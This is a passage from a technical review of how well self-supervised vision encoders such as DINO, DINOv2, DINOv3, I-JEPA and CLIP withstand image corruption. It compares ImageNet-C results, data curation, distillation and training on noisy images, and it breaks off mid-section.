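*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies attention instead of a linear encoder. It uses hypothetical images with $P$ patches divided into areas, and all the patches in an area share one feature. A "global" area, such as the main object, covers more than roughly $\sqrt{P}$ patches, and a "local" area covers fewer. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it starts by attending equally to every patch.

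Under the masked loss, the network predicts a hidden patch as a weighted average of the visible ones. To fill in a leaf, it has to average other leaf patches, because attention to anything else adds error. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution, so that by the end of training, nearly all of each hidden patch's attention goes to visible patches in its own area. When the global area is much larger than the others, the network first learns to ignore it when predicting patches in the local areas, and then learns to attend to each patch's own area.

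The contrastive loss compares averages over whole images, so two views can match because of a single shared feature. The global area has the most patches and therefore gets the largest gradients at the start. Attention to it grows first and is enough to minimize the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that every patch, wherever it is, ends up attending almost entirely to the global area.

This agrees with Park and colleagues, who measured local attention in SimMIM and uniform attention in MoCo v3. It also strengthens the case that the objective causes the difference, because the contrastive proof uses only random masking as augmentation, so attention can become global without color changes or blur.

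The proof suggests a possible link to noise sensitivity, although it doesn't address accuracy on noisy images. Averaging $m$ patches with independent noise divides the noise variance by $m$. A patch that attends evenly to 100 patches would reduce the variance to 1%, compared with 11% for one that attends to nine. Global attention might therefore help with sensor noise. It would help much less with fog or blur, which affect neighboring patches in similar ways. This is speculative, since a trained transformer has many layers and heads.

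### Predicting embeddings without heavy augmentation

MAE differs from DINO both in what it predicts and in how it augments images. I-JEPA (2023), short for image-based joint-embedding predictive architecture, helps separate the two. Like MAE, it predicts hidden regions and uses no color changes or blur, but it predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels. One encoder processes a large visible part of the image. A predictor receives its output and the positions of four hidden blocks. An averaged teacher, as in DINO, processes the whole image and supplies the target embeddings. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, write the loss over the target patches $T$ as

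$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\left\lVert \frac{\hat{z}_i}{\lVert\hat{z}_i\rVert} - \frac{z_i}{\lVert z_i\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_i$ is the predicted embedding and $z_i$ the target.

If predicting embeddings were enough to make an encoder robust, I-JEPA should do about as well as DINO. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) tested this by training linear probes on frozen ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. It averaged accuracy over Gaussian noise, blur, JPEG compression, contrast and brightness at severity 3, using 10,000 validation images. A separate test gave the encoder only a random quarter of the patches. LeJEPA matches augmented views without a teacher, and DSeq-JEPA is a variant of I-JEPA that predicts the most salient regions in order.

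| Encoder | Clean | Corrupted | Share lost to corruption | Only 25% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2% | 58.2% | 18% | 44.3% |
| iBOT | 73.7% | 64.2% | 13% | 55.5% |
| LeJEPA | 70.5% | 57.1% | 19% | 51.8% |
| I-JEPA | 71.0% | 43.9% | 38% | 62.2% |
| DSeq-JEPA | 74.0% | 54.5% | 26% | 64.1% |
| Simple I-JEPA | 72.2% | 49.4% | 32% | 66.4% |
| PhiJEPA | 71.9% | 60.9% | 15% | 64.8% |

I-JEPA and DINO are within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy on clean images, but DINO is 14 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Predicting embeddings is therefore not enough to make an encoder robust to corruption. I-JEPA performs far better than DINO when patches are missing, so training an encoder to predict hidden regions helps it handle missing information but not damaged information.

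The last two rows suggest that augmentation improves robustness. Simple I-JEPA is a streamlined version with one prediction step. PhiJEPA adds random color changes, blur and noise during pretraining, and a second predictor that maps the result to the embedding of the clean image. Accuracy on corrupted images rises by 11.5 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The augmentations resemble four of the five test corruptions, all but JPEG compression. Yamada and Tsai don't report corruption results for a version with the augmentations but without the second predictor, so some of the gain could come from the new loss. They also pretrained each of their own configurations only once.

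The table doesn't include MAE, so it can't be used to compare predicting embeddings with predicting pixels. Video encoders offer a rough comparison. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests V-JEPA, which predicts embeddings of hidden video regions, and VideoMAEv2, which predicts their pixels. On corruptions other than elastic distortion, which badly hurt every encoder, the first V-JEPA kept 93% of its accuracy and VideoMAEv2 kept 90%. But V-JEPA was also 10 points more accurate on clean video, and the ranking of all five encoders in the study exactly followed their clean accuracy, so the small gap is weak evidence that predicting embeddings helps.

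Tests on chest X-rays show how much encoders with related objectives can differ. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) froze four JEPA encoders and trained a small network on top of each to detect 14 conditions in clean X-rays. One encoder, I-JEPA, had learned from natural photographs, and the other three from medical images. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks an image with a condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Each corruption is at its strongest setting.

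| Encoder | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Noise hurts I-JEPA badly but hardly affects the medical encoders, while brightness and contrast changes do the reverse. Mansur and colleagues report a 17% drop in I-JEPA's score under noise, but this drop erased about three quarters of the amount by which its score exceeded chance (0.5). The medical encoders' stability under noise is less impressive because their scores on clean images were already close to chance.

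The network on top of the encoder also affects the scores. A plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's features scored 0.75 on clean X-rays, well above the 0.65 in the table. When Mansur and colleagues replaced the added network with one that rounds features to the nearest of 128 learned vectors, CheXWorld's clean score rose to 0.70, but noise then lowered it to 0.61. Apparent resistance to noise can therefore disappear when the same frozen encoder is given a better classifier. The study includes no masked autoencoder, contrastive encoder or label-trained encoder, so its results can't show that predicting embeddings causes any of these weaknesses.

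## How robust are DINOv2 and DINOv3, and what explains it?

A linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features reaches an mCE of 19.6 on ImageNet-C. That is about a third of the scores for frozen MAE and the first DINO, though the DINOv3 test used larger images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep DINO's basic method, in which a student network learns to match a teacher that is a slow-moving average of the student. But Meta also changed the loss, the training images, the model size and the way small encoders learn. Because it made many of these changes together, it is hard to tell which ones made the encoders robust.

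### What DINOv2 adds to DINO's loss

DINO's original loss compares only whole views. Oquab and colleagues added iBOT's masked-patch loss, which makes the student reproduce the teacher's output for each patch hidden from the student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \sum_k p_{t,i}^{(k)} \log p_{s,i}^{(k)}$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches, and $p_{t,i}$ and $p_{s,i}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for patch $i$. The target comes from the teacher's features, so this loss, unlike MAE's, doesn't reward exact pixel detail.

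Another new term, called KoLeo, spreads the features out. For a batch of $n$ images it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \min_{j \neq i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the normalized class token of image $i$. The loss looks only at each image's nearest neighbor in the batch. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the term pushes hardest on images whose features nearly coincide. It has a weight of only 0.1.

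Oquab and colleagues removed each term in turn and tested the resulting encoders on ImageNet-A, the set of hard but unaltered photographs, rather than on ImageNet-C. KoLeo raised accuracy there from 70.6% to 72.8%, and the masked-patch loss raised it from 72.0% to 72.8%. Each also added half a point on clean images. The terms mattered much more for other tasks. KoLeo raised the score for finding images of the same landmark from 55.6 to 63.9, and the masked-patch loss raised the score for labeling individual pixels from 44.2 to 47.1.

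The best evidence on how the masked-patch loss affects corruption robustness comes from Yamada and Tsai's tests of encoders pretrained only on ImageNet. iBOT, which is essentially DINO with this loss added, was 6 points more accurate than DINO on corrupted images and 2.5 points more accurate on clean ones. The loss therefore probably helps, but this gain is too small to explain most of the gap between DINO and DINOv2.

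### How the 142 million images were chosen

DINOv2 learned without labels from a curated set of web images. Oquab and colleagues started with more than a billion web images and removed near-duplicates, including near-copies of images in the test sets, which left 744 million. They then searched this pool for images similar to those in about two dozen existing datasets.

They measured similarity with the features of an earlier self-supervised transformer. For each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, they retrieved the 32 closest web images, which gave 41 million. For each image in ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, they retrieved four, which gave 57 million. They also included the 14 million ImageNet-22k images. These three sets make up 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%.

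Most of the other seeds were small labeled datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, food, pets, street scenes and indoor scenes. Oquab and colleagues sorted the web pool into 100,000 clusters and, for each of these datasets, took up to a million images from the clusters where the dataset's own images were concentrated.

The training didn't use any of the labels. But people had collected the ImageNet photographs to illustrate particular categories, and that choice shaped nearly four fifths of the training set. ImageNet-C contains altered photographs from the same categories.

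### ImageNet-C scores by model size

Oquab and colleagues trained ViT-g, with 1.1 billion weights, from scratch. They distilled the smaller released encoders from it, training each small student to match the outputs of the finished ViT-g instead of those of a teacher made by averaging the student's own past weights. The table gives linear-probe results on 224 × 224 images. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. The last column is a rough conversion that treats the scores as mCE.

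| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-S/14 | 81.1% | 54.4 | 30% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 84.5% | 42.7 | 22% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 86.3% | 31.5 | 13% |
| DINOv2, ViT-g/14 | 86.5% | 28.2 | 10% |
| iBOT, ViT-L/16 | 82.3% | 43.9 | 21% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G/14 | 86.2% | 45.3 | 25% |

Larger DINOv2 encoders are much more robust. The three smaller encoders were trained with the same teacher and the same images, so they differ mainly in capacity. From ViT-S to ViT-L, the share of accuracy lost to corruption fell by more than half.

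DINOv2's ViT-L and OpenCLIP's much larger ViT-G are almost equally accurate on clean images, but DINOv2's corruption score is 13.8 points better, which corresponds to roughly 11 points of accuracy on corrupted images. This lead is specific to corruption, but on artistic renditions of objects, OpenCLIP scored 87.8% and DINOv2's ViT-L scored 74.4%.

The comparison doesn't show that captions make an encoder fragile, because the models also differ in image augmentation and training data. CLIP-style training usually does little more to images than crop them, while DINO, whose code DINOv2 builds on, trains on blurred and recolored views. OpenCLIP's images also came from a broad web collection rather than from a search for pictures resembling ImageNet.

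### Against label-trained encoders of the same size

Oquab and colleagues include no label-trained encoder in their ImageNet-C results, but other papers allow a rough comparison. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* introduces Proteus, a set of small encoders distilled from DINOv2 using only the ImageNet training images. It compares them with DeiT encoders, which learned from ImageNet labels and from a label-trained convolutional network as teacher. For ViT-Large, the label-trained encoder in the table is the one Paul and Chen tested.

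| Size | Label-trained: clean accuracy, mCE | DINOv2: clean accuracy, mCE | Proteus: clean accuracy, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 74.5%, 67.4 | – | 75.2%, 67.3 |
| ViT-Small | 81.2%, 54.6 | 81.1%, 54.4 | 81.8%, 50.5 |
| ViT-Base | 83.4%, 46.1 | 84.5%, 42.7 | 84.9%, 38.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.2%, 45.5 | 86.3%, 31.5 | 86.2%, – |

At the Small size, DINOv2 and the label-trained network perform almost identically on both clean and corrupted images, even though DINOv2 had a hundred times as many training images and a billion-weight teacher. At the Base size, DINOv2 leads by 3.4 points of mCE, partly because its clean accuracy is higher. The lead is wide only at the Large size.

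Part of the 14-point gap for ViT-Large comes from Paul and Chen's weak baseline, but DINOv2 is still 11 points better than the supervised ViT-Large in the MAE paper. DINOv2's frozen ViT-g also beats the fine-tuned MAE ViT-Huge by about 6 points, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. However, the MAE encoder was trained only on ImageNet.

The protocols differ in ways that could favor either model. All of DeiT's weights were trained with labels and strong augmentation, while for DINOv2 only a linear probe was trained with labels, on crops. DINOv2 also divides each image into 256 patches, compared with 196 for DeiT.

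### Is it the number of images?

DINOv2's ViT-L is 12.4 points better on ImageNet-C than iBOT's ViT-L, which was trained on ImageNet-22k's 14 million images. DINOv2 was trained on ten times as many images, but Oquab and colleagues' experiments suggest that this doesn't explain the gap.

DINOv2 rebuilt iBOT and changed its recipe step by step, using a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-22k throughout. Larger batches, KoLeo and several smaller changes raised probe accuracy on clean images from 83.2% to 84.5%. A ViT-L trained from scratch on DINOv2's 142 million images also reached 84.5%, while one distilled from a ViT-g reached 86.3%. The recipe and the teacher therefore seem to explain the gain in clean accuracy. The extra images seem to have contributed little, unless they made the teacher better.

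Another experiment tested that possibility by training ViT-g on four sets of images for the same number of steps.

| Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k (14 million) | 85.9% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-22k without ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 85.3% | 70.3% |
| Unselected web images (142 million) | 83.3% | 59.4% |
| The curated set (142 million) | 85.8% | 73.9% |

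Pretraining on ImageNet-22k worked about as well as pretraining on the curated set, which has ten times as many images. A set of unselected web images as large as the curated set did much worse, scoring 14.5 points lower on ImageNet-A. The content of the images seems to matter far more than their number, at least for tests built on ImageNet's categories.

ImageNet-A contains no artificial corruption, so this evidence is indirect. But ReLICv2's accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped when Tomasev and colleagues pretrained it on general web images, which supports the same conclusion.

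### What Proteus adds

Proteus keeps DINOv2 as the teacher but changes the images from which the student learns. The student copies the teacher's class token and patch features, and from a partly hidden image it also has to predict the teacher's features for the hidden patches. It uses no labels. Each part of the loss is a squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat v_{\text{class}} - v'_{\text{class}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat v - v' \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat v_{\text{hidden}} - v'_{\text{hidden}} \rVert^2$$

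where $v'$ stands for the teacher's features and $\hat v$ for the student's, mapped to the same length.

The Proteus encoders were distilled from DINOv2 using 1.2 million images, while the official DINOv2 encoders were trained using 142 million. At both ViT-Small and ViT-Base size, the Proteus encoders have about 4 points lower corruption error on ImageNet-C. A student therefore doesn't need the large collection to inherit DINOv2's robustness on this benchmark, though the teacher may have needed it.

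Proteus's ViT-Base learned from DINOv2's ViT-L, while the official ViT-Base learned from the more robust ViT-g, so a better teacher can't explain Proteus's lower error. Concentrating on ImageNet photographs probably helped, since the test uses the same kind of photograph. Proteus also follows DeiT's training recipe, which normally includes strong augmentation that could have lowered the error on its own.

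The comparison between Proteus and DeiT is cleaner, since both were trained on the same images with similar recipes. Compared with DeiT's label-trained teacher, the DINOv2 teacher made no difference to mCE at the Tiny size but lowered it by 4.1 points at Small and 7.5 at Base, while clean accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. Larger students evidently gain something from DINOv2 that the label-trained teacher doesn't provide. But the teachers also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the absence of labels may not explain the improvement.

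Much of what a student learns comes from the teacher's outputs rather than the variety of the training images. Training a Proteus ViT-Small on images from only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8 points. When all the training images were crops of one large picture, it still reached 63.7%.

### How DINOv3 scales the method

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the main network from DINOv2's 1.1 billion weights to 6.7 billion. Training begins with nearly the same loss as DINOv2's. The team started with 17 billion public Instagram images and used DINOv2's features to group them into clusters of similar images, with larger clusters containing smaller ones. Sampling evenly across the clusters gave 1.689 billion images that cover rare subjects as well as common ones. They added images retrieved for their similarity to seed datasets, as in DINOv2,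 and some public datasets.

One in ten of DINOv3's training steps uses only photographs from the standard ImageNet training set. In one million steps of 4,096 images each, that amounts to about 410 million image presentations, or 320 passes through ImageNet. This is comparable to a complete pretraining run on ImageNet alone, so we can't attribute DINOv3's robustness on ImageNet-C purely to broad exposure to web images.

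Very long training caused a new problem. Classification kept improving, but the features of individual patches became less tied to their own part of the image, and the labeling of pixels got worse after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with Gram anchoring. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the student's normalized patch features, and those of $X_G$ the patch features of an earlier, undamaged version of the network. The added loss is

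$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the similarity between two patches of one image, so the features can keep changing as long as patches that were similar in the earlier network remain similar.

Gram anchoring probably didn't cause DINOv3's low corruption error. It raised a pixel-labeling score from 50.3 to 55.7, but clean ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Siméoni and colleagues didn't test its effect on ImageNet-C separately, so a small benefit is possible.

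DINOv3 also distilled the 7-billion-weight network into smaller encoders, including convolutional networks called ConvNeXt. These can be compared with published ConvNeXt networks that learned from ImageNet-22k labels, although the comparison does not cover corrupted images. At the Large size, with 256-pixel images, the label-trained network was slightly more accurate on relabeled ImageNet photographs (89.6% against 88.9%). The DINOv3 version was much more accurate on artistic renditions (81.3% against 58.4%) and 4 points better on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. Both networks have the same architecture, but DINOv3's teacher learned from over a hundred times as many images.

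### Image-only against text-supervised encoders

The next table gives linear-probe results from *DINOv3*. All the encoders received images large enough to produce 1,024 patches, so the scores shouldn't be compared directly with those measured at 224 pixels. SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and EVA-CLIP were trained by matching images with text. AIMv2 was trained to predict both pixels and text, and AM-RADIO was distilled from several networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

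| Encoder | Training signal | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | Images only | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder, ViT-G | Images and text | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | Images only | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIO, ViT-g | Several teachers | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2, 3 billion weights | Images and text | 87.9% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g | Images and text | 89.1% | 30.0 |
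| Web-DINO, 7 billion weights | Images only | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion weights | Images and text | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca, ViT-g | Images only | 84.8% | 40.0 |

The original table also lists three very large transformers trained with labels on billions of images, but gives no ImageNet-C scores for them. Its ImageNet-C scores therefore compare image-only training with text-supervised training, and don't show whether DINOv3 is more robust than an equally large encoder trained with labels.

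DINOv3 has the lowest mCE, although SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are more accurate on clean images. Among the four image-only encoders, mCE falls steadily as clean accuracy rises. A straight line between DINOv2 and DINOv3 gives an mCE of about 22 at 87.9% clean accuracy. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have that accuracy, but their mCEs are 8 and 11 points above the line. AM-RADIO, which had both kinds of teacher, is 6 points above it. The line is a rough estimate because it is based on only two encoders, but the pattern agrees with the earlier comparison of DINOv2 with OpenCLIP.

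Text supervision alone doesn't explain the differences, though. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 both learned from text and have almost the same clean accuracy, yet their mCEs differ by 7.3 points, more than twice the gap between Perception Encoder and DINOv3.

Web-DINO and Franca help rule out simple explanations for the robustness of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Web-DINO was trained with DINOv2's approach but on uncurated images, and its network is as large as DINOv3's. Its mCE is 7 points worse than DINOv2's, although DINOv2 has only about a sixth as many weights. So neither a self-distillation loss nor a very large network is enough to produce this robustness. The comparison suggests that curation matters, which fits Oquab and colleagues' results with unselected web images, but the training recipes also differ.

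Franca has the same architecture as DINOv2's largest encoder but was trained on publicly available datasets. Its mCE is 16 points worse. It is also 2.5 points less accurate on clean images and uses a different training recipe, so the mCE gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

DINOv3's 4.5-point advantage over DINOv2 is equally hard to attribute to any one change, because the network is six times larger, the image collection is over ten times larger, and training regularly includes ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of selecting images in shorter runs of 200,000 steps. Their full mixture gave 87.2% on clean ImageNet and raw Instagram images gave 84.8%, but they didn't report ImageNet-C results for these versions.

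### Embeddings that move and predictions that don't

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls six widely used encoders "generally non-robust" to everyday image edits, which seems to conflict with good scores on ImageNet-C. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders and DINOv2's ViT-L and ViT-g on nine edits, including JPEG compression, blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. They first measured how far each edit moved an image's embedding, rather than whether a classifier still recognized the image.

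Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions $x_k$ of an image:

$$R = \min_{c}\, \max_{k}\, \lVert f(x_k) - c \rVert$$

The embeddings $f(x_k)$ have length 1, so $R$ is 0 if no edit changes the embedding and 1 if the edits scatter it evenly in all directions. For DINOv2's ViT-L, the average radius was 0.038 under JPEG compression and 0.146 under defocus blur.

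These values are less alarming than the verdict suggests. Two points in a ball of radius $R$ are at most $2R$ apart, so two embeddings of length 1 in that ball have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - 2R^2$. Any two versions of the image therefore have a similarity of at least 0.957 when the radius is 0.146, and at least 0.997 when it is 0.038. Liu and colleagues set no radius above which an encoder counts as non-robust, and a useful threshold would depend on how far apart the embeddings of different objects are.

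Many shifts in an image's embedding don't change a linear probe's prediction. The probe scores class $a$ above class $b$ when $(w_a - w_b)^\top f(x)$ is large enough, where $f(x)$ is the embedding and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for the two classes. An edit that shifts the embedding by $\delta$ changes this value by $(w_a - w_b)^\top \delta$. A shift at right angles to $w_a - w_b$ therefore has no effect, and even a shift toward the boundary between the classes doesn't change the prediction if the embedding was far enough from it.

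Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy. The table gives the percentage points lost under each edit by a linear probe on DINOv2's ViT-g and by CLIP's ViT-L, which classified images by comparing them with the class names. Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Edit | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv2, Food-101 | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
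| Brightness | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Defocus blur | 4.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Fog | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Frost | 3.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Glass blur | 3.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Average | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.6% | 94.1% | 68.4% | 92.0% |

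The edits lowered DINOv2's ImageNet score by at most 4.4 points, which is consistent with its ImageNet-C score. They move the embeddings, but rarely far enough in a harmful direction to change the prediction. The edits were also milder on the whole than the ImageNet-C corruptions, which lower the same encoder's score by roughly 9 points.

Edits that move DINOv2's embeddings further tend to reduce its ImageNet accuracy more. Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the accuracy lost was 0.89. The radius is much less useful for judging whether an encoder is good. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP only to keep embeddings from moving under JPEG compression, the average radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adding a loss term that kept the embeddings of unedited images near their original positions preserved the accuracy.

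At the ViT-L size, DINOv2 was steadier than CLIP under compression, noise, fog, glass blur and changes in brightness and contrast, while CLIP was steadier under defocus blur, frost and elastic distortion. DINOv2's advantage under contrast changes but not defocus blur resembles the pattern for self-supervised ResNets, which were trained on similar augmentations. DINOv2's ViT-g was also steadier than its ViT-L under every edit, in line with their ImageNet-C scores. The larger CLIP encoders were generally less steady than the smaller ones.

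The Food-101 columns suggest that ImageNet-C may overstate DINOv2's robustness. DINOv2's average accuracy loss under corruption was two and a half times as large on Food-101 as on ImageNet, even though its clean accuracy was higher on Food-101. As a share of clean accuracy, the loss rose from 2.2% to 5.1%, while CLIP's was nearly the same on both datasets (6.6% and 6.7%). This difference is consistent with DINOv2's robustness depending partly on familiarity with ImageNet-like photographs. It could also come from the probes, because the ImageNet probe learned from 1.28 million labeled images and the Food-101 probe from fewer than 76,000, whereas CLIP needed no probe.

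### Robustness in other uses

Drift matters more for applications that use the features directly than it does for a probe. In *Align & Invert*, Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras (2025) restore damaged pictures with an image generator, using DINOv2's features of the damaged picture in place of those of the unknown original. They describe the features as stable under the blur and loss of resolution in their tests. Depth estimation was less robust in Liu and colleagues' study, where frost raised the error of a depth estimator built on DINOv2's ViT-g from 0.35 to 0.47. No other edit added more than 0.04.

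Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) independently tested DINOv3 on detecting AI-generated pictures in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen 7-billion-weight encoder to separate photographs from pictures made by one generator. They used no augmentation, so neither the encoder nor the classifier was trained on corrupted images for this task. The detector remained stable under moderate blur, noise, resizing and JPEG compression, and compression to quality 55 hardly affected it. Under strong blur and strong noise, it missed many more generated pictures but still almost never classified a photograph as generated.

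Cozzolino and colleagues swapped frequency bands between real and generated images and found that the detector relies mainly on low and middle frequencies. Compression and resizing mostly remove higher frequencies, which would explain why they do so little harm. Blur was also the most damaging corruption when Yu and colleagues adapted DINOv3 to find altered pixels. A low mCE on ImageNet-C therefore does not guarantee that DINOv3 will tolerate heavy blur in a task that depends on subtle traces in the image.

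## Can label-free pretraining be changed to resist corruption?

Meta didn't train DINOv2 or DINOv3 specifically to resist corruption, but other researchers have tried to build resistance in. Changing the pretraining task, as masked frequency modeling does, brought modest gains. A more direct approach is to use damaged images, either during pretraining or when the encoder processes a test image. But damaged training images usually harm label-free training more than training with labels, so adding them to the dataset isn't enough.

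### Pretraining on damaged images

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also reports tests in which the pretraining images were damaged. The researchers again used gamma changes and shuffling, applied in the same way to every image. On ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy across eight alterations. The paper gives an average loss of 6.65% for supervised training, but the eight losses it lists average 11.0%. MoCo v2 lost more than the supervised network in all eight cases, and in the worst case it lost 58.4% while the supervised network lost 24.5%.

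In *Contrastive Learning Relies More on Spatial Inductive Bias Than Supervised Learning*, the same group (Zhong, Tang and colleagues) returned to the question on full ImageNet. They pretrained encoders on shuffled images and tested them on images shuffled the same way.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Unaltered images | Patches rearranged | Pixels shuffled within tiny patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 71.8% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
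| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 64.1% | 35.0% | 57.6% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 64.2% | 35.0% | 58.7% |
| ViT-Base | Labels | 68.7% | 53.8% | 64.1% |
| ViT-Base | MoCo v3 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 48.6% |

Most of the gap comes from rearranging the patches of a 4 × 4 grid. Shuffling pixels within 4 × 4-pixel patches looks more like a slight blur, so it is closer to a common corruption. With this shuffling, MoCo v2 lost 10.0% of its accuracy, BYOL 8.5% and the supervised ResNet 7.7%.

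Random cropping probably explains why rearranged patches do so much harm. Two crops of a dog photograph usually show parts of the animal in their natural positions, so an encoder can match the crops by learning what dogs look like. After rearrangement, each crop contains pieces from distant parts of the scene, and the seams between them fall in different places in each crop. Supervised training uses the same jumbled crops, but each one still has the right label.

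To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the order on CIFAR-10, augmenting each image before shuffling it. The table gives the share of accuracy lost, averaged over four kinds of shuffling. I corrected the first MoCo v2 figure because the paper lists one of the four losses in percentage points instead of as a share.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Shuffled, then augmented | Augmented, then shuffled |
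|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Labels | 20.3% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-18 | MoCo v2 | 22.9% | 6.0% |
| ViT-Small | Labels | 19.4% | 3.5% |
| ViT-Small | MoCo v3 | 24.6% | 5.7% |

Reversing the order removed the small gap between the ResNets and more than halved the one between the transformers, but it also helped the supervised networks a lot. When shuffling comes last, the seams are in the same place in every training image, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network learn the fixed pattern and may even undo it. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that cropping is a special problem for contrastive learning. A supervised ResNet-18 trained without any augmentation provides better evidence. It was 1 to 7 points more accurate on shuffled images than the one trained with augmentation, so cropping scrambled images hurts supervised training too, but only contrastive training depends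 on crops.

Real damage usually happens in the camera, before any augmentation, so reversing the order is rarely possible. Noise, blur and compression may also be less of a problem than shuffling. They reduced the spread of MoCo v2's features by 5.0% on average, compared with 12.2% for shuffling, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that such damage isn't critical for contrastive learning. That conclusion seems too strong, because spread doesn't measure accuracy, and *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* found self-supervised learning considerably more sensitive than supervised learning to a mismatch between the augmentations and the noise in the training images.

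Cole, Yang and colleagues, in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, instead measured how damaging the pretraining images affects accuracy on clean ones. They damaged every ImageNet training image once, pretrained a ResNet-50 on the damaged images, and then trained and tested a linear classifier on the original photographs. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the images again lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about 15%, and cutting the resolution to a quarter lowered it by about 34%. Heavy JPEG compression and salt-and-pepper noise on 1% of the pixel values reduced accuracy much less.

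Low resolution hurt supervised pretraining far less than it hurt SimCLR, and compression hurt supervised pretraining more than halving the resolution did. Both kinds of network were tested on sharper images than they were pretrained on, so Cole and colleagues attribute SimCLR's larger drop to worse features. They suggest that low resolution removes texture the network would otherwise learn from. This fits Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that self-supervised ResNets depend more on fine detail than an ordinary supervised ResNet does.

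### Denoised images first, noisy images later

Sometimes there are no clean images to learn from, as with some medical scans and telescope pictures. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, designed a training schedule for DINOv2 that needs only noisy ones:

1. Train a denoiser on the noisy images. The one they chose, Neighbor2Neighbor, samples neighboring pixels to make two smaller versions of each image. These show nearly the same scene with different noise. A network trained to predict one version from the other can't predict the noise, so it learns to output the scene.
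2. Denoise the whole dataset and pretrain DINOv2 on the result.
3. Continue pretraining on the original noisy images, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning.
4. Discard the denoiser. From then on, the encoder processes noisy images directly.

The restart matters because the learning rate is low by the end of the denoised phase, so the encoder would otherwise adapt little. In a test with moderately strong noise, the denoised phase helped nearly twice as much as the restart, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

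Very strong noise can undo what the encoder learned from denoised images. For this case, Lu and colleagues add an anchor, which is a frozen copy $T_{\text{dn}}$ of the teacher as it was after the denoised phase:

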